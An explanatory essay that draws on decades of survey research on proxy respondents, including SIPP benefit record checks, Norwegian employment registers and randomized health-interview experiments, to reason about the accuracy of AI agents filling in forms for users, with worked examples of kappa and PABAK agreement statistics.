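# What proxy-respondent research reveals about AI agents answering questions for users

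## Answering for someone else, and how the errors are measured

A proxy respondent, or proxy, is a person who answers survey questions about someone else, called the target. The target's own answer is a self-report. When a woman tells an interviewer how many hours her husband worked last week, she is the proxy and he is the target. Government surveys have relied on proxies for decades, and since at least the 1950s researchers have studied how proxy answers differ from self-reports.

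AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, now do something similar when they fill in a form with facts about that user, who is then the target. Survey research deals with people answering for other people, so applying it to software is an argument by analogy, and some findings will carry over better than others.

### Why survey offices accept proxies

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Its interviewers try to question each eligible household member directly, but often one knowledgeable adult answers for everyone in the household. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Collecting Data* gives the reason as "timeliness and efficiency". Just over half of the survey's labor force data comes from people answering for themselves, and proxies in the household supply most of the rest.

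The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which tracks households' income and government benefits over several years, has a stricter rule. Interviewers ask everyone aged 15 or over who is at home to answer in person, and accept a proxy only for those who are absent, unable or unwilling. Even so, *Proxy Reports* (Moore, 2010), a Census Bureau paper from 1990 that was put online twenty years later, reports that proxies gave about a third of the interviews. Interviewers did not have to keep going back until they found an absent person.

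Triplett (2010), in *Can Your Spouse Accurately Report Your Activities?*, gives three reasons for accepting proxies. Some targets are too young or too ill to answer, and leaving them out would bias the results. Interviewing one person about a whole household saves time and money. Sometimes the proxy also knows more than the target, so a self-report is not automatically the better answer, although people tend to assume it is. For example, the person who pays the bills may know more about a couple's finances, and the person who cooks may know best what everyone eats.

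### An AI agent in the same position

Google sells an agent of this kind, called auto browse, in its Chrome browser. Google's *The new era of browsing* reports that testers used it to schedule appointments and fill out "tedious online forms", and that it can complete a form with information from a PDF. The agent draws on the user's preferences, details the user shared earlier and connected apps such as email. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to check, before the agent starts, that it has the correct personal information, and makes them responsible for its mistakes.

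Of Triplett's three reasons, efficiency fits this case best, because the user of an agent can usually answer and is only saving effort. The agent can therefore nearly always ask, unlike a survey interviewer whose respondent is absent. *Fara-1.5* (2026) includes an example in which an agent entered the ratings a user had specified, reached a required comment box for which it had no text, and asked the user what to write. An agent's mistake also has different consequences from a survey proxy's, because it goes onto one person's form rather than making a statistic less accurate.

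For example, a user with a first clinic appointment might tell an agent to complete an intake form with four fields: date of birth, current medicines, drinks last week, and pain today on a scale from 0 to 10. Without asking the user, the agent can fill in a field by repeating something the user said, looking up a record, or inferring an answer from other information it has. The entries below are invented.

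| Field | Repeat | Look up | Infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | The user typed it for a flight booking | Insurance record | Estimate from the year the user left school |
| Current medicines | "I'm on lisinopril", from a chat in March | Medication list from a hospital | Guess from a question about side effects |
| Drinks last week | "Two glasses at dinner on Saturday" | Shop receipts, which show purchases only | "Light drinker, so about three" |
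| Pain today | Only if the user mentioned it today | Usually nothing | Guess from last month's knee injury |

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how users react to conclusions that a chatbot could draw about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* separates memory from inference. Memory consists of facts that a system extracts from what the user typed, stored word for word or in paraphrase. Inference means drawing conclusions that the user did not directly state. They describe this as two hops, from the messages to explicit facts and from those facts to further attributes. In their example, Alice asks a chatbot to help write a short email requesting sick leave. She has not described her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, yet the system can plausibly infer something about all three.

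In the intake example, repeating what the user said earlier is memory in this sense. Records are a separate source because someone other than the user often wrote them. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) similarly separates the two. The assistant can create memories from health conversations, but not directly from the medical records a user connects. Each source can also be wrong in a different way. A remembered statement may be out of date, but the user once made it. A record may be incomplete or stale, and OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the user stops taking it. An inference may be reasonable about people like the user but wrong about the user.

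A fact is inferable for a given agent when the agent can read it in the records it holds or work it out from them. Otherwise the fact is ask-only. Date of birth is nearly always inferable, and today's pain is nearly always ask-only. Whether the agent can infer the user's medicines and drinks depends on what the user has connected. US clinics are already replacing part of their patient paperwork with records that patients share by QR code. The *Provider Kill the Clipboard Guide* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare, lists the contents of these records as history, medications, allergies and insurance, which leaves out last week's drinks and today's pain.

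### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how closely a proxy's answer matches the self-report. Accuracy is how closely an answer matches the truth, which researchers usually judge from an independent record.

Suppose a man took 10 mg of a blood pressure drug for years, until his doctor doubled the dose in the spring. The pharmacy changed the tablets, but he never read the new label. Asked separately, he and his wife both answer "10 mg", so they agree but are both wrong. An agent that repeats what he told it in January will also agree with him and be wrong.

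Disagreement is equally hard to interpret without a record of what people actually did. Triplett examined a national survey of arts participation in which some people answered for their spouse or partner. The share of adults reported to have read a book in the past year was 54.3% with the partner reports included and 55.6% without them. People may overlook some of their partner's reading, or they may overstate their own because reading sounds good. Triplett offers both kinds of explanation and notes that the correct answer was unknown.

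A record check settles such questions by comparing survey answers with administrative or medical records. Moore matched SIPP answers to the files of eight benefit programs, and *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?* compares SIPP earnings with federal tax records. But many facts leave no record. Medicare claims don't include people's ratings of their own health, and no clinic has a record of how much a patient's knee hurts today. The best available test of an agent's entry for today's pain is whether it agrees with what the user would have written.

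### Underreports and overreports

An underreport is a "no" when the truth is yes, and an overreport is a "yes" when the truth is no. To see how researchers turn these errors into rates, suppose an agent answers one yes-or-no question from the medicines field, whether the patient takes a blood thinner, for 200 users. A pharmacist then establishes the truth for each. The numbers are again invented.

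| | Takes one | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent entered "yes" | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Agent entered "no" | 8 | 171 | 179 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The agent got 17 of the 200 wrong, a total error rate of 8.5%, which Moore calls misclassification. The underreport rate is the error rate among people whose true answer is yes, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The overreport rate is the error rate among those whose true answer is no, here 9 out of 180, or 5%. The agent missed two in every five patients on the drug, even though its total error rate looks tolerable.

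Researchers need records for the whole sample to calculate both rates. If they look up only the people who said "yes", they will find overreports but no underreports. Moore therefore used what he calls a full design, which checks both "yes" and "no" answers.

### Measuring agreement

Several statistics describe how well two sets of answers match, and they can give very different impressions of the same data.

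Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose five patients would rate their pain at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and an agent enters 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though every entry is one point too low. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using correlation in place of a measure of agreement.

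Percent agreement is the share of cases in which the two answers match. In the blood thinner table it is 183 out of 200, or 91.5%. This measure is simple to understand but easily inflated, since an agent that entered "no" for everybody would have scored 90%.

Cohen's kappa is a correction for matches that would occur by chance. As *Intra-Rater and Inter-Rater Reliability of a Medical Record Abstraction Study* sets it out, the formula is

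kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each side gives each answer. The agent entered "yes" for 10.5% of the users, and 10% truly take the drug. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, both would be "yes" in 0.105 × 0.10, or about 1% of cases, and both would be "no" in 0.895 × 0.90, or about 80.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 81.6%, and kappa is (0.915 − 0.816) / (1 − 0.816), or 0.54. For the agent that always enters "no", kappa is exactly 0.

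Kappa has an awkward property of its own. When nearly everyone falls into one category, chance agreement is already so high that a few mismatches pull kappa down sharply, and a comparison between a rare condition and a common one becomes unfair. Many health researchers therefore report the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which fixes chance agreement at the level of blind guessing among the available answers. With k answer categories that level is 1/k. Putting 1/k into the formula above and writing p for observed agreement gives

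PABAK = (kp − 1) / (k − 1).

For a yes-or-no question this reduces to 2p − 1, the form used in *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*. The same percentage agreement scores higher when there are more categories. Agreement of 56% gives (5 × 0.56 − 1) / 4, or 0.45, on a five-point item, but only 0.12 on a yes-or-no item, where random guessing would give 50% agreement.

These figures are close to real ones. For *A pilot study among older adults of the concordance between their self-reports* (2016), researchers interviewed 25 married couples in Iowa, and the spouses agreed at most 56% of the time on five-point ratings of current health. The researchers follow a common convention that labels scores of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "excellent". The simple formula treats a mismatch between "good" and "very good" as equal to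 one between "poor" and "excellent".

PABAK can also make agreement look better than it is. The blood thinner table yields 0.83, which counts as excellent, but the agent that always enters "no" gets 0.80. As a safeguard, *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting agreement separately for "yes" and for "no", alongside ordinary kappa. To get the figure for "yes", researchers double the number of shared "yes" answers and divide by that doubled number plus all the mismatches, which gives 24 / (24 + 17), or 59%. The figure for "no" is 95%. When the rare answer is the dangerous one, the 59% is more informative than any of the summary scores.

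### The selection problem

All these measures describe a given set of answers. Comparing proxies with self-respondents raises a further difficulty because people who have others answer for them differ from people who answer for themselves. A raw comparison mixes the effect of who answered with differences between the people the answers are about.

The blood thinner example shows how badly an overall error rate can mislead. Suppose another 200 patients fill in the form themselves. They are older, and 80 of them take the drug. If they make errors at the same rates as the agent, 40% for underreports and 5% for overreports, they will make 32 underreports and 6 overreports. That makes 19% of their answers wrong, against the agent's 8.5%. The agent looks more than twice as accurate, although it does no better for any given patient. Moore found this pattern in SIPP, where self-respondents made more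 errors overall partly because they were more likely to be receiving benefits. He therefore calculated underreport and overreport rates separately.

That step removes only one source of confusion. In the tax record study, 75% of single people reported their own earnings all year, compared with 38% of married people. Married and single people also earn different amounts, so a gap between proxy-reported and self-reported pay may reflect marital status more than who did the reporting. Following the same person over time only partly solves this. Someone who takes a better-paid job with longer hours may be out when the interviewer next calls, so a proxy answers instead. The new job then explains both the change in pay and the switch to a proxy.

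Moore therefore warns that if some characteristic makes people both hard to reach and hard to report on accurately, insisting on self-reports would cost money without reducing the errors. The same caution applies to agents. People who have an agent fill in an intake form may have short medical histories, or long ones that they are tired of typing out, and either would change the number of errors however good the agent is.

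Researchers get around this problem in two main ways. They randomly assign who answers, or they collect both a proxy answer and a self-report for each target, often in a smaller group called a validation subsample. The second method is easy to arrange with an agent, because the user can fill in the same form without seeing the agent's answers.

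## Proxy answers checked against records and tested by random assignment

*Self/Proxy Response Status and Survey Response Quality*, a 1988 review by Jeffrey Moore of the U.S. Census Bureau, found little convincing evidence for survey researchers' long-held assumption that people report more accurately on themselves than anyone else can report on them. Moore argued that most of the studies he reviewed could not have settled the question either way, so he did not conclude that proxies were just as accurate.

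The argument goes back at least to 1957, when Cartwright published a pilot experiment in which husbands reported many more illnesses of their own than their wives reported for them. According to Moore's later paper on SIPP, Cartwright considered three causes: a husband's illness might matter less to his wife than to him, she might not know about it, or she might be tired after answering for herself. All three would make the wives' figure too low, and none allows for the husbands' figure being too high.

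Many later researchers compared people who answered for themselves with people who had proxies, and attributed the differences in their answers to the proxies. Biggs (1992), in *Self/Proxy Respondent Rules and Data Quality*, reviewed this evidence for Statistics Canada and agreed with Moore that it proved little. Many of the studies did not account for selection, and many had no outside standard, such as records, to check the answers against.

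Thornberry (1987), in *An Experimental Comparison of Telephone and Personal Health Interview Surveys*, adds a problem with going back to the target after a proxy has answered. The target has to remember further back, and the earlier interview may have influenced the new answers. Thornberry also describes early studies that checked answers against outside records from hospitals and doctors. These studies tended to favor self-reports, but they compared people who happened to be at home with people who were out, so they could not isolate the effect of using a proxy.

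A decisive study would need to check answers against records and randomly assign who answers. Each study below, whether a record check or an experiment, does only one of these.

### The SIPP record check

Moore's own record check, one of the most thorough, covers the first two rounds of interviews for the SIPP panel that began in October 1983. In each round, people said which benefits they had received in each of the previous four months. Moore and his colleagues obtained payment records for eight government programs in Florida, New York, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and used software to match them to survey respondents by details such as name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. They chose the four states for convenience, so the results do not represent the whole country.

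The survey interviewed about 5,000 households, with 11,000 people, in the four states. Moore excluded about 2,700 children under 15, about 350 adults who had refused to give a Social Security number, and about 500 adults without answers for all eight months. That left roughly 7,550 people for the four federal programs. For the four state-run programs, he also excluded New York, leaving about 5,200 people, because of doubts about some of the state's files.

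The table shows first-round results. The underreport rates are averages over the four months, and the last two columns give the total error rates. AFDC (Aid to Families with Dependent Children) was then the main cash welfare program for poor families.

| Program | Underreport rate, self | Underreport rate, proxy | Recipients with proxies | All errors, self | All errors, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
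| AFDC | 46.8% | 77.3% | 22 | 1.19% | 0.91% |
| Food stamps | 25.3% | 36.1% | 36 | 1.40% | 0.93% |
| Unemployment insurance | 41.3% | 54.5% | 68 | 1.26% | 1.83% |
| Workers' compensation | 44.5% | 73.3% | 15 | 0.46% | 0.70% |
| Civil service retirement | 15.9% | 16.7% | 6 | 0.27% | 0.11% |
| Social Security | 5.6% | 9.9% | 238 | 2.50% | 1.71% |
| Supplemental Security Income | 26.1% | 24.1% | 29 | 0.57% | 0.46% |
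| Veterans' benefits | 17.8% | 17.3% | 42 | 0.66% | 0.47% |

Proxies missed more benefits than self-respondents did in the same six of the eight programs in both rounds. The very large gaps for AFDC and workers' compensation are based on very few people. With 22 AFDC recipients, one person whose proxy forgets the benefit in all four months raises the proxy underreporting rate by between four and five percentage points. Proxies did significantly worse in both rounds only on AFDC, but all five statistically significant differences in underreporting showed more omissions by proxies.

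The AFDC results also show why Moore separated the underreport rate from the total error rate. Proxies failed to report three quarters of true recipients' benefits, yet their total error rate was lower than self-respondents' because a smaller share of the people they answered for had received AFDC. About 2.7% of self-respondents (94 of 3,541) had received it at some point in the four months, compared with 1.3% of people with proxies (22 of 1,671).

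Self-respondents, however, were slightly more likely than proxies to overreport, that is, to claim a benefit that was not in the records. The difference was significant in both rounds only for Social Security, where the first-round rates were 1.8% for self-respondents and 0.9% for proxies.

Moore thought that comparing proxies with self-respondents distracted from the bigger problem of underreporting. People reporting on themselves left out almost half of their months on AFDC and about 40% of their months on unemployment insurance. Underreporting would still have been unacceptably high if the Census Bureau had banned proxies. Respondents were even worse at reporting changes. Self-respondents on workers' compensation did better than any other group on any program, but even they failed to report 52.6% of the times they had started or stopped receiving it from one month to the next. Respondents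 tended to give the same answer for all four months covered by an interview, so changes seemed to happen between interviews. Moore found no sign that proxies made those false changes more common.

Moore then looked for conditions that should be especially hard on proxies, including the passage of time. If proxies start with a weaker memory of someone else's affairs, they should lose it faster. For each of the two groups, Moore subtracted the error rate for last month from the error rate for four months ago, then compared the results. None of the differences came close to statistical significance. A reviewer objected that the calculation used only people whose benefits had been the same at both ends of the period, which might leave just the easy cases. Moore repeated it with everyone included and found no reason to change his conclusion.

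The other condition was workload. SIPP proxies nearly always answered for themselves first, and in a large household they might then have to report on several other people. Moore compared households of three or more people with smaller ones to see whether size raised the error rate more for proxies than for self-respondents. He found three significant effects scattered across the programs, and in two of them living in a larger household raised the error rate more for self-respondents.

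These tests had little statistical power because some compared groups of a few dozen people or fewer, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. Moore gave more weight to patterns that held across programs and rounds than to single tests. By that standard, proxies probably do fail to report benefits more often than recipients do, but we don't know how large the gap is or how much of it would disappear if the people they answered for had responded themselves.

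Moore suspected that self-respondents made little use of what they knew, which would explain why they had only a small advantage over proxies. He cites interviews in which SIPP respondents avoided searching their memories and relied on partial knowledge and rules of thumb, so self-respondents and proxies were both estimating.

This undermines the user's own answer as a standard for judging an AI agent's accuracy. If an agent had read these AFDC payment files correctly and been graded on whether it agreed with what recipients told the interviewer, it would have been marked wrong for nearly half of the months in which a self-respondent really had received the benefit. Checking such an agent against records would also have a flaw. If the agent copies an entry from a file and a researcher checks the entry against the same file, the test shows only that the agent copied correctly and would miss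 any mistake in the file.

### Medical conditions

Berk, Horgan and Meyers (1986) asked whether self-respondents report more health problems than proxies because they report more accurately or because they are less healthy. They compared a national household survey with a survey of medical providers and found that using proxies did not increase misreporting. Proxies and self-respondents made errors at comparable rates for mental illness, and proxies did better than the patients for physical conditions that carry a stigma.

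Embarrassment would explain the result for physical conditions. Moore mentions an older hypothesis that proxies feel less threatened by a sensitive question and have less reason to make a good impression. *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?* describes similar evidence on voting. Highton found lower voter turnout in proxy reports than in self-reports, and argued that proxies felt less pressure to exaggerate. Proxies had no such advantage on mental illness, perhaps because relatives share the embarrassment or do not know about the illness.

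Berk and colleagues checked reported conditions with providers, which makes their study more informative than a count of how many conditions proxies and self-respondents each mention. But providers can confirm only the conditions they know about, so a condition for which someone never sought treatment would look like an overreport. The proxies also weren't assigned at random.

An agent filling in a medical form feels no embarrassment, so it may enter a condition that the user would have left off. A record check would count that entry as correct even if the user had good reasons for omitting it.

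### Earnings

The evidence on pay comes from much better records. *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?* links SIPP's 2004 panel to W-2 forms, which US employers use to report each worker's pay to the government. The researchers subtracted each person's W-2 figure from their annual earnings in the survey. Around half of the respondents had a proxy report their earnings for at least one month of the year, and 16% for the whole year.

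Proxies added no substantial bias to reported earnings for married people, but they significantly lowered reported earnings for single women. The researchers had expected marriage to matter because many couples manage their finances together, whereas a parent or roommate answering for a single person is less likely to have seen that person's bank statements. They had also expected larger understatements for women, since proxies might undervalue women's paid work. The result for single women is consistent with both expectations, and it shows that a single figure for "proxy error" can hide large differences between groups.

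Earlier record checks had disagreed. One study matched the CPS for 1977 and 1978 to Social Security records and found little bias in proxy reports of pay. Those records were capped, so they could not show how far off a report was when pay exceeded the cap. Another study matched the 1996 SIPP panel to tax records and found that proxies underreported pay. Both results fit the later finding that a proxy's accuracy depends heavily on whom the proxy is answering for.

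Bias also has a narrow meaning in these studies. It is the average error, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one wife overstates her husband's salary by $10,000 and another understates her husband's by $10,000, the average error is zero. A government statistician can accept that, but if two agents made the same mistakes on two loan applications, both applications would be wrong. A low average error therefore gives little assurance about an agent that acts for one user at a time.

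### Employment

*Using Register Data to Evaluate the Effects of Proxy Interviews*, by Thomsen and Villund, uses the Norwegian Labour Force Survey to separate the effect of having a proxy from the effect of being someone who needs one. The survey covers about 24,000 people a quarter, and about 15% of responses come from proxies, who must be a spouse or parent. Norwegian employers also report jobs to a national register, mostly directly from their computer systems, so researchers have a source on employment that does not depend on interview answers.

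Thomsen and Villund used the register to sort people into similar groups rather than treating it as the truth, because it has delays and errors and defines a job somewhat differently. From 1997 to 2008, the employment rate among people with proxies averaged about 14 percentage points below the rate among self-respondents. When they compared only people with the same register status, the gap shrank to about 6 points, both for people on the register and for people off it. More than half of the original difference therefore came from who had proxies. Many were young people whose parents answered because the interviewer could not reach them, and fewer of these young people had jobs.

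An invented example shows how the sorting works. The numbers are chosen to reproduce both of those gaps.

| | Self-respondents | People with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the job register | 75% | 65% |
| Reported as employed, among those on the register | 95% | 89% |
| Reported as employed, among those not on it | 15% | 9% |
| Reported as employed, everyone | 75% | 61% |

Within each register group, proxies report an employment rate 6 points lower. The other 8 points of the overall gap arise because a smaller share of the people with proxies are on the register.

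The same example explains why Thomsen and Villund concluded that proxy answers contain some extra error but still make the survey better. They compared two estimates of national employment with a benchmark for what the survey would have found if everyone had answered for themselves. They calculated the benchmark by weighting self-respondents' employment rates in each register group by the size of that group in the full sample.

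In the example, proxies supply 15% of the answers, so 73.5% of the whole sample is on the register. The benchmark is (0.735 × 95) + (0.265 × 15), or 73.8%. Using only self-respondents gives 75%, 1.2 points too high, because it leaves out hard-to-reach people without jobs. Using everybody gives (0.85 × 75) + (0.15 × 61), or 72.9%, 0.9 points too low, because proxies miss some jobs. In the real data, the corresponding averages were 1.3 points too high and 0.8 points too low, so leaving out people with proxies caused more error than the proxies' mistakes did.

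The method assumes that, among people with the same register status, chance alone determines who answers in person. Thomsen and Villund doubt this because they found in other work that the sample had too many employed people even among those with the same register status. They therefore think their benchmark is slightly too high and that proxies do less harm than the calculation suggests.

Proxies improve the Norwegian survey's national average by adding people who would otherwise be missing. That reason for using proxies does not apply to an agent filling in a form for one user. The relevant result for the agent is that proxies failed to report some jobs that the people they answered for would probably have reported themselves.

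### Choosing the respondent at random

Random assignment addresses selection directly. If a survey randomly picks one adult in each household to answer for everyone, the people who report on themselves and the people they report on are alike on average. If the two sets of answers differ, either people reported differently on themselves than on others or some of the chosen people did not take part.

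*The effects of respondent rules on health survey reports* (Mathiowetz and Groves, 1985) describes an experiment of this kind, a telephone version of the US National Health Interview Survey run in late 1979. Thornberry gives its detailed results. Interviewers chose the respondent at random in half of the households, and in the other half they spoke to any knowledgeable adult, usually whoever answered the phone.

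The table shows the households where interviewers chose at random who would answer. It leaves out people living alone, who can only report on themselves. They spent 182.7 days ill in bed per 100 people per quarter, more than self-respondents in larger households. An acute condition is a short-term illness or injury.

| What respondents reported | About themselves | About others |
|---|---|---|
| Days in bed, per 100 people per quarter | 102.1 | 226.9 |
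| Doctor visits, per 100 people per quarter | 124.8 | 168.4 |
| Dentist visits, per 100 people per quarter | 50.1 | 67.6 |
| Acute conditions, per 100 people per quarter | 98.2 | 119.0 |
| People with a chronic condition | 33.7% | 29.6% |
| People with a hospital stay in the past year | 13.0% | 11.8% |

People reported more than twice as many days in bed for others in the household as for themselves, contrary to the usual belief that proxies miss things. Proxies reported more in questions about recent events, but self-respondents tended to report slightly more in questions about the past 12 months.

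Some of the difference might come from people who were chosen but not interviewed. Men made up 43.5% of the self-respondents and 53.6% of the people with proxies, and young adults were also underrepresented among self-respondents. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for age and sex, and the estimates still imply that the odds of a reported recent day in bed were about twice as high when a proxy answered. Proxies also still reported significantly more lost workdays and dental visits. They had reported fewer chronic conditions, but after the adjustment that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

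Without medical records, the experiment cannot show whether the proxies remembered more real events or invented some. Many health researchers treat the higher count as more accurate because record checks have shown that people generally underreport illness. Thornberry points out that the studies relying on this rule offered no evidence for it. The rule would also make proxies the better reporters here, which few of the researchers who used it would have expected.

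An earlier experiment on the same national survey had produced the usual result, with higher figures when more people answered for themselves. In the spring of 1972, interviewers visited households in person and switched every two weeks between two rules about who could answer. Under the standard rule, adults who were at home answered for those who were out, and 67% of adults reported for themselves. Under the stricter rule, 96% did. The stricter rule produced higher figures on eight of ten health measures, six of them significantly. Reported days of lost work rose from 117.6 to 140.7 per 100 people per quarter, a sizable effect given that the rule changed who answered for only about three adults in ten.

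The two experiments differed in several ways, and Thornberry suspects that the wording of the questions mattered most. Interviewers in people's homes asked some questions about the whole family at once, such as "Did anyone in the family go to a dentist?" A respondent could easily overlook someone who was out of the room. Telephone interviewers asked the main questions about each adult separately, which may have prompted respondents to think harder about the others. The experiment did not test this explanation, and Thornberry called for more research. If it is right, some apparent proxy error comes from how the question is worded, and better wording can remove it.

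In another experiment, the program that developed SIPP randomly divided households into two samples. It accepted proxies as usual in one and insisted on self-reports in the other. According to Biggs, requiring self-reports raised their share by about 20% and the cost of data collection by 4% to 6%. Fewer people completed an interview, but those who did left fewer questions unanswered. Moore's 1988 review suggested that these two effects might cancel out, leaving the data about equally complete under either rule.

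Self-respondents in that experiment also consulted records more often and rounded their incomes less. These are only indirect signs of accuracy, because nobody checked the reported incomes against the true ones. They do suggest that self-respondents have an advantage partly because they can look up their pay stubs. An agent with access to the user's pay stubs could consult them every time, which would put it in a better position to report income than most human proxies and some self-respondents.

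### Disability and work in later experiments

More recent experiments have not produced a simple rule either. In Lee, Mathiowetz and Tourangeau's *Perceptions of Disability*, interviewers telephoned 1,002 American households in 2001, each with at least two people aged 40 or over. They asked for the person with the most recent birthday, a common way to choose roughly at random. That person said whether they considered themselves to have a disability, then answered the same question about another adult in the household. About two weeks later, interviewers reached 800 of the households again. They were to interview the same respondent in a random half of the households and the other adult in the rest.

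In the first interview, 16.2% of people answering for themselves reported a disability, and proxies reported one for 15.8% of the people they answered for. In the second, the figures were 17.1% and 12.0%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the birthday method let households decide who came to the phone, and that this hid a difference in the first interview. That is plausible, but they could not test it. Taken alone, the first interview would have supported a confident conclusion that proxies report disability about as often as people do for themselves, and the second that they report it less often.

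Repeating the question also tested how consistent the answers were. Answers changed in 8.2% of cases when people answered for themselves both times and in 5.7% when the same proxy answered both times, a difference that is not statistically significant. When the person answered in one interview and a proxy in the other, 11.8% of answers changed. Switching respondents therefore introduced differences that real changes in health over two weeks are unlikely to explain.

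More consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate. Lee and colleagues note that someone reporting on their own disability may take account of a recent change that a proxy has not noticed. An agent could likewise enter the same outdated fact on every form and score perfectly for consistency.

No record, including benefit files like Moore's, could have settled who was right, because the question was whether someone considers themselves to have a disability. A man who uses a wheelchair may not think of himself as disabled if his home and workplace suit him. His wife can describe his impairment correctly and still get his answer wrong.

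Answers about employment can also depend on who gives them, even though employment seems more factual. Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues (2010), in *Do Labor Statistics Depend on How and to Whom the Questions Are Asked?*, ran an experiment in Tanzania with four versions of a survey, varying who answered and how detailed the questions were. The share of people in the labor force differed by as much as 10 percentage points between versions. Proxies reported fewer men in the labor force, fewer men working in agriculture and shorter working hours for women.

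Part of the 10-point range comes from question wording rather than proxies. A short set of questions without an initial check for any kind of employment lowered the number of women counted in the labor force, and lowered measured paid employment for both sexes. The experiment shows that the choice of respondent changes the statistics, but without records it cannot establish which version was closest to the truth.

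Bardasi and colleagues attribute the proxy differences to household members not knowing enough about one another. The age gap between the respondent and the person they answered for was especially important, while differences in sex and education seemed to matter less. Norwegian parents answering for their grown-up children may also know too little about them, though Thomsen and Villund did not establish why proxies missed jobs.

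An American study described by Biggs fits this account. Researchers interviewed students who lived away from home, then asked someone in the parental household about the students' jobs over the same three months. Most of the errors were omissions. Proxies failed to report wage information that the student had given in a quarter of cases, but reported a job that the student had not mentioned less than 3% of the time. They were more likely to know about jobs with higher pay and longer hours. The study had only 167 matched pairs and no payroll records, so its figures are rough.

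## Partners interviewed separately: which questions proxies get wrong

The study of students and their families used a paired design, in which researchers collect a self-report and a proxy answer about the same person. This design works even for things that leave no record, such as moods, opinions and meals out, so one study can compare many kinds of question.

### How the paired design works

*A pilot study among older adults of the concordance between their self-reports* reports interviews with 25 Iowa couples. Each spouse, alone with an interviewer, answered a long health questionnaire and, after a ten-minute break, answered it again on the other's behalf. This gave two comparisons per couple, one about the wife and one about the husband. *Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding* (Schwarz and Wellens, 1994) describes a German survey in which 271 couples filled in questionnaires at home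 while an interviewer waited with them so that they could not consult each other.

Paired studies measure agreement, so they cannot show which of the two people is right. In *Predicting Others' Behavioral Frequencies*, Bickart, Phillips and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment that let them check people's reports against a computer log. Each member of 90 couples spent 20 minutes alone at a computer, looking through hotels, restaurants and activities for a vacation the couple might win, while software logged every option they opened. The couples then planned the vacation together, and afterwards each partner reported how many options they had looked at and how many the other had. Self-reports correlated with the log at 0.64, and reports about the partner at 0.34.

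Those two figures show that low agreement is partly due to errors in the self-reports. Even if a partner had known the exact numbers, their answers would have had a correlation of only 0.64 with the self-reports. For real partners, if the two people's errors were unrelated, the correlation between their answers would be 0.64 × 0.34, or about 0.22.

The other weakness is that the couples who take part may not be typical. Schwarz and Wellens expected to recruit 200 couples from 1,200 people in an existing survey. Very few volunteered once they heard that the researchers would compare partners' answers, so Schwarz and Wellens had to recruit from several other surveys as well. The couples who took part agreed with each other more than couples in other studies had. The Iowa couples were also volunteers, mostly white and highly educated, and had been married for 46 years on average. *A pilot study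 among older adults of the concordance between their self-reports* therefore concludes that its results probably understate the problem nationally.

### What couples discuss and what they do together

Sudman, Bickart, Blair and Menon (1994) interviewed 200 couples by telephone in Champaign County, Illinois, for a broad paired study whose results also include face-to-face interviews. For each question, they compared couples who discussed the topic more with those who discussed it less, or couples who did the activity together more with those who did so less. The table gives the average correlations between self-reports and partners' reports, from the tables that Schwarz and Wellens reproduce.

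| Couples compared by | Questions | Interview | More | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 8 on behavior, health and income | Telephone | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Discussion | The same 8 | Face to face | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Discussion | 20 on attitudes | Telephone | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Discussion | 4 on attitudes | Face to face | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Shared activity | 5 on television and drinking | Telephone | 0.62 | 0.48 |
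| Shared activity | 10, adding meals out and snacks | Face to face | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Couples who discussed the topic more agreed slightly better in every row, but their correlations were only about 0.1 higher. Even at a correlation of 0.49, one partner's answers account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other's (0.49 squared is 0.24). Doing the activity together made a bigger difference, especially in the face-to-face interviews. For the number of lunches eaten out in a month, the correlation was 0.87 among couples who more often ate lunch out together and 0.03 among the rest. For breakfasts, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.04.

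Part of that advantage comes from doing things together. If a couple always eat out together, a husband can give his own number for his wife and be right, without knowing anything else about her habits. An agent doesn't eat out, so it has no number of its own to give, but it does take part in some of what the user does. It can count the restaurant tables it booked, though it will miss the times the user walked in without a booking.

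The two interview methods produced different results even on the same questions. Agreement on the eight questions about behavior, health and income was lower face to face. On the five television and drinking questions that both methods covered, the averages were 0.76 and 0.37 face to face, compared with 0.62 and 0.48 by telephone. For attitudes, the choice of questions explains part of the gap. The face-to-face interviews covered four attitudes, toward labor unions, the National Rifle Association, women's groups and environmental groups. On those four, the telephone averages are 0.55 and 0.40, somewhat closer to the face-to-face figures than the averages for all 20 are.

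In some individual results, couples who talked less about a topic agreed better on it. By telephone, couples who talked less about newspapers agreed better on how many each partner read (a correlation of 0.68, against 0.36 for couples who talked more). Face to face, couples who talked less about missed days of work or school agreed very well on how many there had been (0.82), while the answers of couples who talked more were essentially uncorrelated (−0.05). For income, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.79 by telephone but 0.24 and 0.33 face to face, and it is hard to see why the type of interview would make such a difference to the same fact. It is more likely that some of the groups were small, so that a few unusual couples could change a correlation a lot, which makes the averages more trustworthy than any single figure.

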